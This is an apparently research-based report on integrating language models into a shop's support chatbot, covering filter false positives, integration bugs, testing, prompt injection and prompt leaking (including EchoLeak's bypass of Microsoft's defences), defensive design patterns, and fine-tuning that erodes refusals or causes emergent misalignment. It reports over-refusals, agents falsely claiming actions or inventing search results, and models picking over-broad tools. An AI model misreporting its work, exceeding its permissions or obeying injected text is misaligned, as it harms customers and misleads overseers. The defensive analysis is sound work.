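The developer will need to repeat any tests when the model changes. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, but notice for previews may be as little as two weeks. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5, which retires on December 11, 2026. It gave three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, announcing on October 14 that they would shut down on January 14. OpenAI reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons but does not say whether either applied. A shop using either model has to choose a replacement, test it and switch during the Christmas season. OpenAI emails customers who are actively using a model, so the shop should learn of the shutdown if someone reads those emails.

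### Strict and loose defaults

Strict filters interfere with ordinary work. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, the developer of a French-language chatbot reported that Azure had blocked an instruction to ask new users whether they preferred the formal or the informal word for "you". The filter had labelled it sexual content of medium severity.

Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, described an application that refused to book medical appointments even after the developer had set the violence and self-harm filters to their loosest level. The refusal was a polite apology, which sounds more like a result of the model's training than a filter's error message. If so, no filter setting would have solved the problem. These are two complaints from a support forum and don't show how common such errors are.

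Security and biology are harder cases because legitimate requests can look the same as dangerous ones. OpenAI may temporarily withdraw a customer's access to some models if it detects suspicious cybersecurity activity in the traffic. Vetted professionals can avoid such blocks through Trusted Access, but in managed company workspaces this covers only approved internal users, not customers. In November 2026 OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, a separate model for investigating vulnerabilities. Developers must set it up before their first request. Arrangements like these let a provider keep strict defaults for everyone else, but specialists have to complete paperwork.

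A default matters more when more developers keep it, and those who don't know a setting exists will keep its default. Google could count how many developers keep the default filter settings in the Gemini API, because they send their settings with their requests.

This favours strict defaults for content filters. A developer soon discovers a filter that is too strict, because the product fails in front of customers and somebody investigates, but a missing filter produces no error message, and the developer may first learn of it from news coverage. Azure's filters are on by default, anyone can adjust them, and they are hard to switch off completely, so they suit inexperienced developers better than Google's arrangement. The drawback is for people like Mujtaba, who cannot tell which part of the system is refusing. Microsoft could solve much of this problem by naming the responsible part in every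 refusal.

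## Faults in wiring a model into ordinary software

Many failures start in the code that connects a model to the rest of the application, whereas filters and default settings deal with what the model reads and writes. This code is about as easy to write as the code for a payment service, but it fails in less familiar ways.

### How a model differs from other services

A payment service that receives the same request twice should respond the same way both times. A model may not, because it usually picks each word partly by chance. A customer who reports a broken kettle might get a refund on one run and a request for a photograph on the next. Developers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called *temperature*, but replies can still vary at low temperatures, as Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*. One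 successful run therefore shows only that the model can give the right answer.

A payment service comes with a specification that lists the fields it accepts and the errors it returns. Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?* that models have no comparable specification. A model accepts any text up to a maximum length, and nobody can state in advance which requests it will answer correctly or in what format. Providers now offer *structured output*, which holds replies to a fixed format. This can guarantee that a refund field contains a number, but not that the number is correct.

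The third difference is that a model's wrong answers often look just like its right ones. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported that it had started the user's application, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected a request. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the log showed no such actions. In another case, an agent with a web search tool made up search results without running a search. A developer could have caught either failure by comparing the reply with the log, but would have had no reason to do so from the reply alone.

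*LIDL* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that even when an error message appears, it may point to the wrong place. In one case, the message pointed to a call to OpenAI's API, but the fault was in the code that had put an empty list of tool results into the request. In another, users asked an assistant called evo.ninja "what can you do?" and it searched the web for an answer. This happened because nobody had written a prompt for questions about the assistant itself, though a programmer would naturally suspect the code that chose which agent should respond.

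### A hundred applications in 2024

Shao and colleagues made the first broad count of such faults. They studied the May 22, 2024 versions of 100 open-source applications from GitHub. All of them used *retrieval*, in which the application searches a store of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. From more than 3,000 issue reports, the researchers confirmed 320 user-reported defects, sorted them into patterns and then searched every application for each pattern. They ended up with 546 defects in 18 patterns, and 77 of the applications had more than three types of defect.

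Exceeding the *context limit*, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once, was the most common of the faults that could affect any of the applications. Shao and colleagues found it in 85 applications. Quivr, a document assistant, sent the entire chat history with each request and exceeded its 4,096-token limit after three or four exchanges. Robby-chatbot put the full text of a PDF into the prompt, so a long document such as *Le Petit Prince* lost part of its text before it reached the model. Fifty volunteers graded a sample of Robby-chatbot's answers and were dissatisfied with about 63% of them.

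Context limits have grown much larger since then, so a children's book now fits, but a tool that returns too much data can still exceed them. In one case Chen and colleagues collected, a user asked for a single database record, the agent retrieved ten thousand, and the next request was too long for the model.

In 83 applications the code did not check the format of its input. PDF-ChatBot accepted any PDF but could not read scanned pages or handwriting, so it treated a scanned document as an empty file. Auto-GPT, an early agent, crashed on a text file that used an older character encoding. Many current models can read a scanned page if the application sends it as an image, but not if the application still tries to extract the text first and sends the model an empty result.

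The third pattern, unclear context in the prompt, affected 77 applications. In these cases, the prompt lacks information or instructions the model needs, and the model makes up something plausible. ChatIQ, a chatbot for the workplace messaging service Slack, generated a claim that an inland city produced seafood. When a user asked about a planned meeting, it found the right email but added an annual gathering and a training plan that the email did not mention. Shao and colleagues suggest telling the model to answer precisely from the given file, which they expect to reduce these fabrications but not eliminate them.

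All of these could annoy a customer, but only some could harm one. The table lists the consequences that Shao and colleagues assigned to seven of their patterns, and what each might mean for a shop's support chatbot.

| Fault | Applications affected | Consequences in the study | In the shop's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context limit exceeded | 85 of 100 | Crashes, wrong answers | The refund policy drops out of a long conversation |
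| Input format not checked | 83 of 100 | Crashes, wrong answers | A scanned receipt counts as no receipt |
| Unclear context in the prompt | 77 of 100 | Wrong answers | The chatbot invents a returns policy |
| Unnecessary output | 36 of 100 | Slow, unfriendly, costly | The customer scrolls through three paragraphs |
| No restrictions in the prompt | 14 of 100 | Wrong answers | The chatbot explains how to break into an account |
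| New documents overwrite old ones | 8 of 100 | Crashes, wrong answers, insecurity | One product's safety notice replaces another's |
| Users' data not kept apart | 10 of the 19 where it could arise | Insecurity | A customer reads somebody else's order |

Of the 18 patterns, the study labels only the last two "insecure", which undercounts the safety problems. Its example of missing restrictions is a GPT-3 application that answered a question about hacking into someone's social media account, which the researchers themselves call a serious ethical and legal problem. Wrong answers are harder to classify because the harm depends on the product. Losing the end of a document is a nuisance in a tool that summarises novels but dangerous in one that summarises patients' drug allergies. Overlong replies are a quality problem in almost any product.

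Shao and colleagues counted a failure as a defect only if a developer could reduce it by changing how the parts of the application work together, without retraining the model or repairing somebody else's library. Integrators could therefore at least partly fix all 546 defects, many with a simple patch. But because this definition excludes failures that integrators can't fix, their study doesn't show what share of all failures integrators could prevent.

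It is also weak evidence about what the developers knew. The researchers believe many developers are unaware that models need clean, standardised input. They may well be right, but they studied code and issue reports and did not ask the developers.

### What later studies found

Integration faults were still common in 2026. In *LLM Code Smells* (2026), Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues scanned 692 open-source projects for nine poor practices and found at least one in 73.5% of the projects. The practices include setting no upper limits on requests, leaving out the system prompt, not using structured output and not fixing the model's version. These make trouble more likely but aren't necessarily bugs. Shao and colleagues used a stricter standard, so the two studies can't show whether integrators have improved. The scanner missed about 28% of the instances that the researchers had found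 by hand in a sample, and about 9% of its alarms were false.

Chen and colleagues studied a narrower group of 255 bugs that appear only when code mishandles a particular reply from the model. The most common symptom was a *silent error*, in which the agent seems to work normally but gives a wrong result without warning. There were 108 silent errors and 71 crashes. Silent errors resulted in 54 of the 67 cases where the model did not follow its instructions, and in 18 of the 20 where it made a false statement about what it had done or seen.

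The bugs came from four products. Codex and Gemini CLI, the coding agents that OpenAI and Google build themselves, had 172 of them, including 89 of the 108 silent errors. These companies know the most about their models, so a lack of machine-learning expertise is unlikely to explain those mistakes. The other two products, LangChain and CrewAI, are frameworks that let developers plug in models from many companies. Crashes made up 37 of LangChain's 47 bugs but only 2 of Codex's 82. Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI and Google have fewer mismatches over message formats because they design the model and the code to fit each other, which an outside integrator cannot do. These figures count user reports and don't measure failure rates.

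The surrounding code often determines how much damage a model's mistake does. When a model gave a tool an unexpected value, LangChain usually crashed, CrewAI usually displayed a raw error message, and Gemini CLI often sent the error back to the model, which tried again and sometimes got stuck in a loop. Trying again makes sense after a failed file edit, but in the shop it could pay the same refund twice if the first payment went through before the error.

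Developers and users also disagree about whether to fix bugs in the model or in the code around it. In one case Codex overwrote a user's changes to a file without asking, and the user proposed that the code check the file's version first. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". If OpenAI's engineers couldn't solve it in the surrounding code, a web developer using the same model probably can't either. Of the 255 bugs, developers explicitly blamed the model for 39 and merged human-written code fixes for 62. Most of the rest had no clear resolution.

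Developers who run open-weight models themselves first have to get them working. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 705 failures that users of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models had reported by April 2025. Crashes made up 61.1% and incorrect behaviour 33.9%. The main causes were problems in the computing environment, such as incompatible software versions (45.7%), and users' own settings (25.4%). Most of these failures are quality problems rather than safety problems, because a chatbot that isn't running can't mislead users.

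Studies of issue reports probably undercount silent errors, which are harder to notice than crashes. For example, a customer who receives a believable but false returns policy may never report it.

### What developers test

Developers usually guard against faults with automated tests, which are small programs that run part of an application and check the result. They can rerun the tests after each change. Hasan and colleagues examined how agent developers use these tests and found that only 439 of 1,144 active Python applications had more than one test file, although the search would have missed files with unusual names.

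The researchers then manually classified 382 tests from these 439 applications and 377 from 39 frameworks. More than 70% of the testing effort went into predictable parts, such as tools and workflows. The part where the model plans what to do received less than 5%, and prompts appeared in about 1% of tests. In the applications, about 1% used DeepEval, which can use a language model to grade replies.

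Only about four of the 382 sampled tests (1%) concerned prompts, so the exact rate is uncertain. The sample is also weighted towards ten large projects, which supplied about 70% of all the applications' tests. But prompt tests would still be rare at three times that rate, even though integrators use the system prompt to specify what the product should do. Hasan and colleagues warn that quality may decline unnoticed when the provider updates the model.

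A later study is more encouraging, partly because it counts projects instead of tests, so a project needs only one test to count. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 open-source agents, each with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. Of these, 87.3% had conventional tests and 60.5% had tests related to security or safety. About half had some way to evaluate the agent's behaviour, such as a benchmark, but only eight projects, or 5.1%, tested it against hostile inputs. Dai and colleagues did not assess how well any of the tests worked.

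In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how well ten popular agents' own tests worked. They identified the code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that reads a tool request and carries it out. On average, the tests ran 44% of the lines of this code and 41% of its branches, the alternative paths that a program can take. The tests also missed about two-thirds of the small artificial faults that the researchers inserted.

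Results varied widely around the averages. Kimi Code's tests caught 71% of the inserted faults and RD-Agent's caught 4%. All ten projects replace the model with scripted replies during testing, which makes tests cheap and repeatable. Kimi Code does this better than most, with reusable tools for producing realistic replies and whole sequences of events. Xiong and colleagues then built a program that writes such tests automatically, and it found 122 bugs in the agents, 88 of them previously unknown.

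Kimi Code's advantage comes from good software engineering, which requires little knowledge of how models work. The other nine agents all have some tests, so their developers know how to write them, and lack of time or interest may explain the gaps as well as ignorance does. Studies of code repositories also miss testing done elsewhere, such as in a provider's dashboard or in a developer's own trial conversations.

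### How many tests are enough

A developer can use scripted replies to test whether the code handles a given reply properly, but has to run the real model many times to estimate how often it will produce a bad one. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that the usual Python testing tools have no built-in support for outputs that vary, and calls for checks on the results of repeated runs.

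The number of runs needed depends on the failure rate the developer wants to rule out. If a chatbot fails in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* straight passes, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that would produce a perfect score only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* for more than about 20 tests.

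| Tests passed without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 50,000 conversations at that rate | Chance of missing a fault that strikes 1% of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 22,500 | 95% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 7,000 | 82% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1,500 | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 500 | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 | Practically none |

Suppose the shop's developer tries 20 conversations and all go well. The true failure rate might be zero, but it could be as high as 13.9%. A fault that affects 1% of conversations has an 82% chance of not appearing in any of the 20. Over 50,000 conversations, it would appear about 500 times. A careful programmer used to predictable software could easily take 20 clean runs as proof that the chatbot works.

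The calculation assumes that the tests are like a random sample of future conversations, which a developer's own tests rarely are. Real customers misspell product names, switch languages, combine two complaints in one message and get angry. Running the same question 300 times measures the failure rate for that question alone, and running 300 rewordings of it is not much better. The assumption fails completely when an attacker searches for the one message that works. The developer also has to start the count again after changing the model or system prompt.

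Someone must also recognise the failures, and reading 300 conversations at two minutes each takes ten hours. A second model could grade them, but if it detected only half of the failures, 300 conversations with none flagged would support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 2% instead of 1%. After launch, real conversations are the most realistic tests, and users reported 320 of the 546 defects that Shao and colleagues counted. A shop that keeps logs and reads a random sample of them can find faults that its customers haven't noticed.

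Rules that the developer puts in code need far fewer tests. The developer can replace the model with a script that requests a $6,000 refund on another customer's order, and check that the shop's code refuses. Ordinary code that refuses this request once will refuse it every time, whatever the model writes around it, so a few tests can cover the refund cap. Xiong and colleagues sampled decisions from the ten agents and found that those enforcing a policy were the best tested, but the existing tests tried every outcome for only 15 of those 30.

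## Prompt injection and the permissions given to a model

A refund cap in code matters most when somebody is trying to control the model's requests through prompt injection.

### How an email can become an instruction

Suppose the shop lets its chatbot answer the support inbox as well as the chat window. Each incoming email then goes through these steps:

1. The shop's code takes the system prompt, which contains the refund policy, and adds descriptions of the lookup and refund tools.
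2. It adds the text of the email, with a label marking it as a customer's message.
3. The provider's software turns everything, labels included, into one long sequence of tokens.
4. The model predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats this until it has written a reply or a tool request.
5. If the model requested a tool, the shop's code runs it and adds the result to the sequence, and the model continues from there.

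Nothing in the fourth step separates the shop's text from the customer's. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that a model has no distinct categories for instructions and data and only predicts the next token. Database software, by contrast, can keep commands strictly separate from data. Providers train their models to follow an order of authority, which makes injection harder, but the labels that order depends on are also tokens, so they influence the prediction without enforcing anything.

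An attacker can write an email that looks like a note from the shop's management, and the model may act on it. The hostile text could also be in a product review or an order note that the application fetches while helping an innocent customer.

A filter that sees only the text can't reliably catch prompt injection. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same request to delete a file can be legitimate from one person and an attack from another. Such a filter can't block all the attacks without also blocking legitimate work, so the application has to know who is asking and what that person is allowed to do.

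### What an attacker can gain

The damage depends mostly on what the shop's code lets the model do.

| What the chatbot can do | Worst result of a hostile email |
|---|---|
| Answer from the public help pages | A false or embarrassing reply |
| Look up the logged-in customer's own orders | Little more, if replies go only to that customer |
| Look up any order | The attacker receives other customers' names and addresses |
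| Refund the customer's own orders, up to $50 each | The shop loses up to $50 an order |
| Refund any order, for any amount | The shop loses whatever is in its payment account |

The model could be equally confused in all five cases. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and to ask what the worst outcome would be.

The same analysis applies to older kinds of web attack. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) finds that the weakness is usually in a part of the application that trusts the model's output, such as a database that runs whatever query it receives, and that the model gives an attacker a way to reach it. In attacks on a test application run with each of seven models, the models differed widely in how well they resisted, so the choice of model affects the odds that an attack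 succeeds.

Limiting a model's tools is also worthwhile when nobody is attacking. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models that could choose between a limited tool that was enough for the task and a more powerful one. Most chose the powerful tool at a noticeable rate, and more often after a failed attempt. The best models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-5.2, did so less than 10% of the time. *FORTIS* (2026) describes one way this happens. A model asked to act on several items picks a tool that acts on all of them at once, including items it wasn't asked about, instead of using the single-item tool repeatedly. For example, a shop's chatbot with a "cancel all orders" tool might use it for a customer who wanted to cancel only two.

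### Leaked prompts in 1,200 applications

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, measured how often users can get an application to reveal its system prompt. They chose 200 applications from each of six platforms where people build and share them: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and platforms run by Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They collected hostile queries from public security forums and sent each one ten times.

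The real prompts were secret, so the researchers asked developers to confirm leaks where possible. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if similar text appeared in at least seven of the ten replies and two researchers independently agreed that it was the prompt.

By this test, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications (89%) leaked. The rate ranged from 81% on the best platform to 93.5% on the worst. All of the leaks exposed the application's task instructions, which a competitor could copy. Far fewer exposed private documents (4.7%), the developer's personal details (2.9%) or how the application used its tools (5.1%).

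The most serious leaks, in 1.6% of cases (about 17 applications), exposed access secrets such as API keys. The developer of a popular travel planner had put the key to a mapping service in the system prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could use the service at the developer's expense. To avoid this, a developer only needs to know that the key belongs in the code that calls the mapping service, which keeps it out of the model's input.

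About 52% of the applications that leaked their prompt contained an instruction to keep it private. Their developers evidently knew about the risk but relied on a remedy that failed. Without the same figure for the 136 applications that did not leak, it is impossible to tell whether the instruction helped. Yang and colleagues designed a better defence that a platform running its own model could add, but it requires access to the model's internals, which an integrator using an API does not have.

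The sampled applications come from builder platforms and often consist of little more than a prompt. They show how easily users can override developers' wishes, but a leaked prompt does much less harm than a false refund.

### Chatbot plugins on 10,000 websites

*When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examines 17 ready-made chatbot plugins installed on more than 10,000 websites. Small organisations without specialists run many of these websites, so they are much more like the shop.

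Eight of the plugins, on about 8,000 sites, took the conversation history from the visitor's browser without checking it. A visitor could rewrite the history and, in seven of the eight, add messages labelled as the developer's. On 300 live sites using the most popular plugin, asking for the system prompt worked 1% of the time, compared with 56% when the request included a forged developer's message.

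Fifteen plugins could also collect text from the website for the chatbot to use, but didn't separate the owner's text from other people's. Kaya and colleagues picked 100 online shops at random and found that 13 of their chatbots could repeat details from customer reviews. An attacker could have put text into those chatbots' input by posting a review.

In laboratory tests with eleven models from 2024 and 2025, the researchers compared a loose system prompt with stricter ones that real sites used. The table shows how often attacks sent as ordinary user messages worked, averaged over the models.

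| Attacker's aim | Loose prompt | Strict prompt | Strict prompt that also forbids coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a sales chatbot write computer code | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Make it send a link of the attacker's choice to the company's staff | 37% | 38% | 37% |

Better wording kept the chatbot on topic but did not prevent misuse of its messaging tool. Rewriting the tool's instructions worked better, cutting successful attacks by 40–75%, but many still succeeded. By April 2025, about two months after the most popular plugin introduced tools, 144 of its chatbots had them switched on. Of these, 42 had tools built by the site's developers, apparently including order lookups and password recovery.

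The website owners could hardly have discovered the forged messages, because the plugins' dashboards didn't show them. The plugin makers were responsible for the mistakes, and Kaya and colleagues infer that the makers did not understand how to secure a language model. Evidence from two popular WordPress plugins supports this inference. Researchers had already found more than ten ordinary web vulnerabilities in each, but in nearly two years nobody had reported that the plugins didn't check the conversation history.

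However, telling the makers about the flaw led to few fixes. Kaya and colleagues informed all eight in October 2024. The maker of the most popular plugin had fixed it by December, which protected about 4,000 websites at once. The maker of the second most popular plugin only added a warning to its logs, because some customers' workflows depended on editing messages. The others did not respond or had not acted by publication. Lack of knowledge was therefore at most one reason that most of these companies had not fixed the flaw.

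### Limiting what the model can do

*Least privilege* means giving each part of a system only the access its job requires. In the shop, the order lookup should take the customer's identity from the website's login, not from the model, so that no wording can make it return another customer's order. Any competent web developer can build this. The drawback is that the chatbot can't help a man with an order his wife placed.

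A model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing, according to a rule David C passes on from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The sender's address on an email is easy to forge, so a model reading the shop's inbox should have only a stranger's privileges until the sender logs in.

The rule also changes the refund tool. Customers may ask for a refund but can't grant themselves one, so a model reading their messages should only be able to file a request. Ordinary code can then check that the order exists, belongs to the customer, is within the returns period and hasn't already been refunded. The code can't check whether the kettle was broken, so the shop must either accept some dishonest claims, as it does when staff take requests by phone, or have an employee decide.

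Having an employee confirm each refund takes time. If one in ten of 50,000 conversations led to a refund request and each check took a minute, staff would spend about 83 hours on the checks. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) warns that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that even careful people can miss data hidden in invisible characters. The shop could reduce the workload by reviewing only large refunds. The employee should also see the order record and the customer's own words, since an attacker may have influenced the model's summary.

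### Design patterns and their costs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend designing an application so that untrusted text cannot trigger any harmful action once a model has processed it. They describe six ways to do this. The skill ratings in the table are rough estimates based on what each method involves.

| Pattern | How it works | What the application loses | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|
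| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests that nobody anticipated | Ordinary programming |
| Plan then execute | The model settles on its tool calls before reading outside text | The ability to change course after reading | Some experience with agents |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns only, say, yes or no | Free comparison between documents | Some experience with agents |
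| Dual model | One model calls tools but never sees outside text, and another reads the text but has no tools | Plans that respond to what the text says | Considerable |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that then processes the outside text | Tasks that are hard to write as a program in advance | Considerable |
| Context minimisation | The code deletes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | Replies that pick up details from the message | Ordinary programming |

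Several of these patterns assume that the user is honest and that the danger comes from other people's documents. That assumption suits a personal email assistant, but in the shop the customer's message is itself untrusted, so a plan based on it may already do what an attacker wants.

For a furniture retailer's support chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector and context minimisation patterns, which are both among the easier ones to build. Under context minimisation, a customer cannot talk the chatbot into a discount, because the model turns the message into a search for current offers and the code deletes the message before the model writes its reply. The design assumes that the chatbot's reference material contains no product reviews, but at the 13 shops that Kaya and colleagues found, the material did include reviews.

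The most elaborate option is CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which cannot call tools, extracts information from untrusted text. The software that runs the program tags every piece of information with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or refuses the call. A policy could, for instance, let the chatbot send an invoice to an address from the shop's customer database but not to one that appeared in an email. Such a policy stops an attacker from changing the recipient of an otherwise legitimate message, which a fixed plan alone would not prevent.

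CaMeL leaves the model unchanged, so it works with models that integrators can reach only through an API. But it needs policies, which would be hard for the shop's only web developer to write, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that even restricted Python is difficult to check for leaks in advance.

Strict isolation can also block legitimate requests. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an email that asks for a travel refund and mentions the department head's approval. An assistant that lets nothing in the email affect its actions will ignore the approval even if it is genuine.

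### Expert companies have the same problem

Prompt injection also affects products built by companies with large AI and security teams, which suggests that untrained developers are not the main cause. Microsoft's assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, can search a user's email and files. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that a single email from an outsider could cause Copilot to send out confidential data when the user later asked it an ordinary work question. The user didn't have to open or click anything.

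*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) lists three Microsoft defences that researchers got past: a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links from replies, and a list of approved sites from which the program could load images. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, before Aim Security published it in June, and reported no sign that anybody had used it against customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

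*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar flaw in the same product, although that one worked only if the user clicked a link. Microsoft fixed it in July 2024. OpenAI fixed a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool in August 2025.

David C considers it quite likely that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack without also blocking some legitimate requests, because an attacker can always invent circumstances in which the request would be proper. An assistant that can't check those circumstances can't tell whether they are real. In their experiments, an automated attacker that adjusted its story in this way succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant that had resisted more than 99% of ordinary attacks. Two of Meta's injection detectors did little better than chance at identifying emails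 that falsely claimed the user's authorisation.

These are good reasons to doubt that expertise can eliminate the model's confusion, but weaker reasons to doubt that it can limit the consequences. The impossibility argument concerns claims that the assistant can't verify, and the shop can look up who placed an order.

Copilot was also much harder to restrict than the shop's chatbot would be, because its purpose is to combine information from across a user's work, including mail from outsiders. Reddy and Gujral treat the mixing of outside email with internal files as a breach of least privilege. Microsoft reportedly added options to keep external messages out of Copilot, but using them makes the assistant less useful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can be made reliably safe with current kinds of model, but think that agents built for one application can be.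 The shop's chatbot has a narrow job, so a developer who knew to restrict it could remove most of the danger without making it much less useful.

### How well current models resist

Models have become much harder to manipulate. None of Anthropic's attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, in 129 scenarios where the model operated a web browser, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% against the previous model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that a later model, Mythos 5.1, is its most robust yet on an external test of this kind.

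A perfect score in 129 scenarios still allows a failure rate of up to 2.3% at the 95% confidence level, assuming that real attacks resemble the tested ones. Attackers can also succeed more often by trying repeatedly. On an earlier Gray Swan test, a single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred attempts 63%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the figure for a hundred attempts would have been 99%, so some targets probably resisted every attack.

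Much of the protection comes from outside the model. VentureBeat reports that browser attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 0.5% with them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gives results with safeguards unless it specifies otherwise. A developer who connects the same model to their own browser tool may not have equivalent protection, so the published rate may not apply. Figures from different providers are also hard to compare. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's tests for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on one type of connection.

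Upgrading to a more capable model can make a badly built application easier to attack. Kaya and colleagues tested what happened when a chatbot plugin retrieved a product page containing a hostile comment. With a loose system prompt, OpenAI's o4-mini followed the comment's instructions in none of ten trials when the page was labelled as a tool's output, but in all ten when the plugin pasted the page into the system prompt, as several real plugins did. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from one in ten to nine in ten, while the older and smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 never followed the instructions. The researchers attribute the difference between models to more capable ones being better at following whatever is in the system prompt.

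## Fine-tuning and model updates

The model behind the shop's chatbot can change while the shop's code stays the same. This happens when the developer fine-tunes the model or the provider replaces it with a newer version. Either way, the chatbot keeps answering customers, so the developer may not notice that its behaviour has changed.

### How harmless examples can weaken safety training

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the billions of numbers that the provider sets during training. Fine-tuning adjusts them using example conversations. The shop might supply 500 old exchanges with customers so that the chatbot learns its staff's friendly tone. Training then makes the staff's replies more probable by reducing the sum of −log *p*(reply | system prompt, message) over all the examples, where *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the example reply. The sum doesn't depend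 on how the model answers a request for malware, so a change that improves the tone can also weaken refusals without increasing the sum.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on public datasets of ordinary instructions and helpful answers, going through each dataset once. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave the models 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that the companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated each reply for harm from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share of replies that received a 5, the most harmful rating.

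| Harmless dataset | Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Alpaca | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Dolly | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, which the researchers kept the same before and after fine-tuning. They suggest that the model may partly forget its safety training as it learns something new, or that training aimed purely at usefulness may pull it away from caution. Adding 250 to 1,000 examples of refusals to the Alpaca data helped GPT-3.5 Turbo only partly, and the rate after fine-tuning was still about 20–22%.

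Expertise would not have prevented this loss. Qi and colleagues used the official recommended settings for Llama-2, and OpenAI's service let customers choose only the number of passes through the data. More aggressive settings on Llama-2 generally made the loss worse, so a careless beginner could do more damage. But an expert's main advantage would have been knowing to test the finished model on harmful requests. A developer who only wanted a friendlier tone has no obvious reason to run that test.

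Both models are now obsolete. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo and its fine-tuned versions. The percentages may not carry over to current models, but the training method still has no protection for refusals unless someone adds it.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained security flaws the requests had not asked for. The resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including recommendations to commit crimes and praise for dictators. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

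The rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight selected questions, but only 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had registered in advance. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that the effect did not appear in two control groups, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the apparent intention behind it seemed to matter too.

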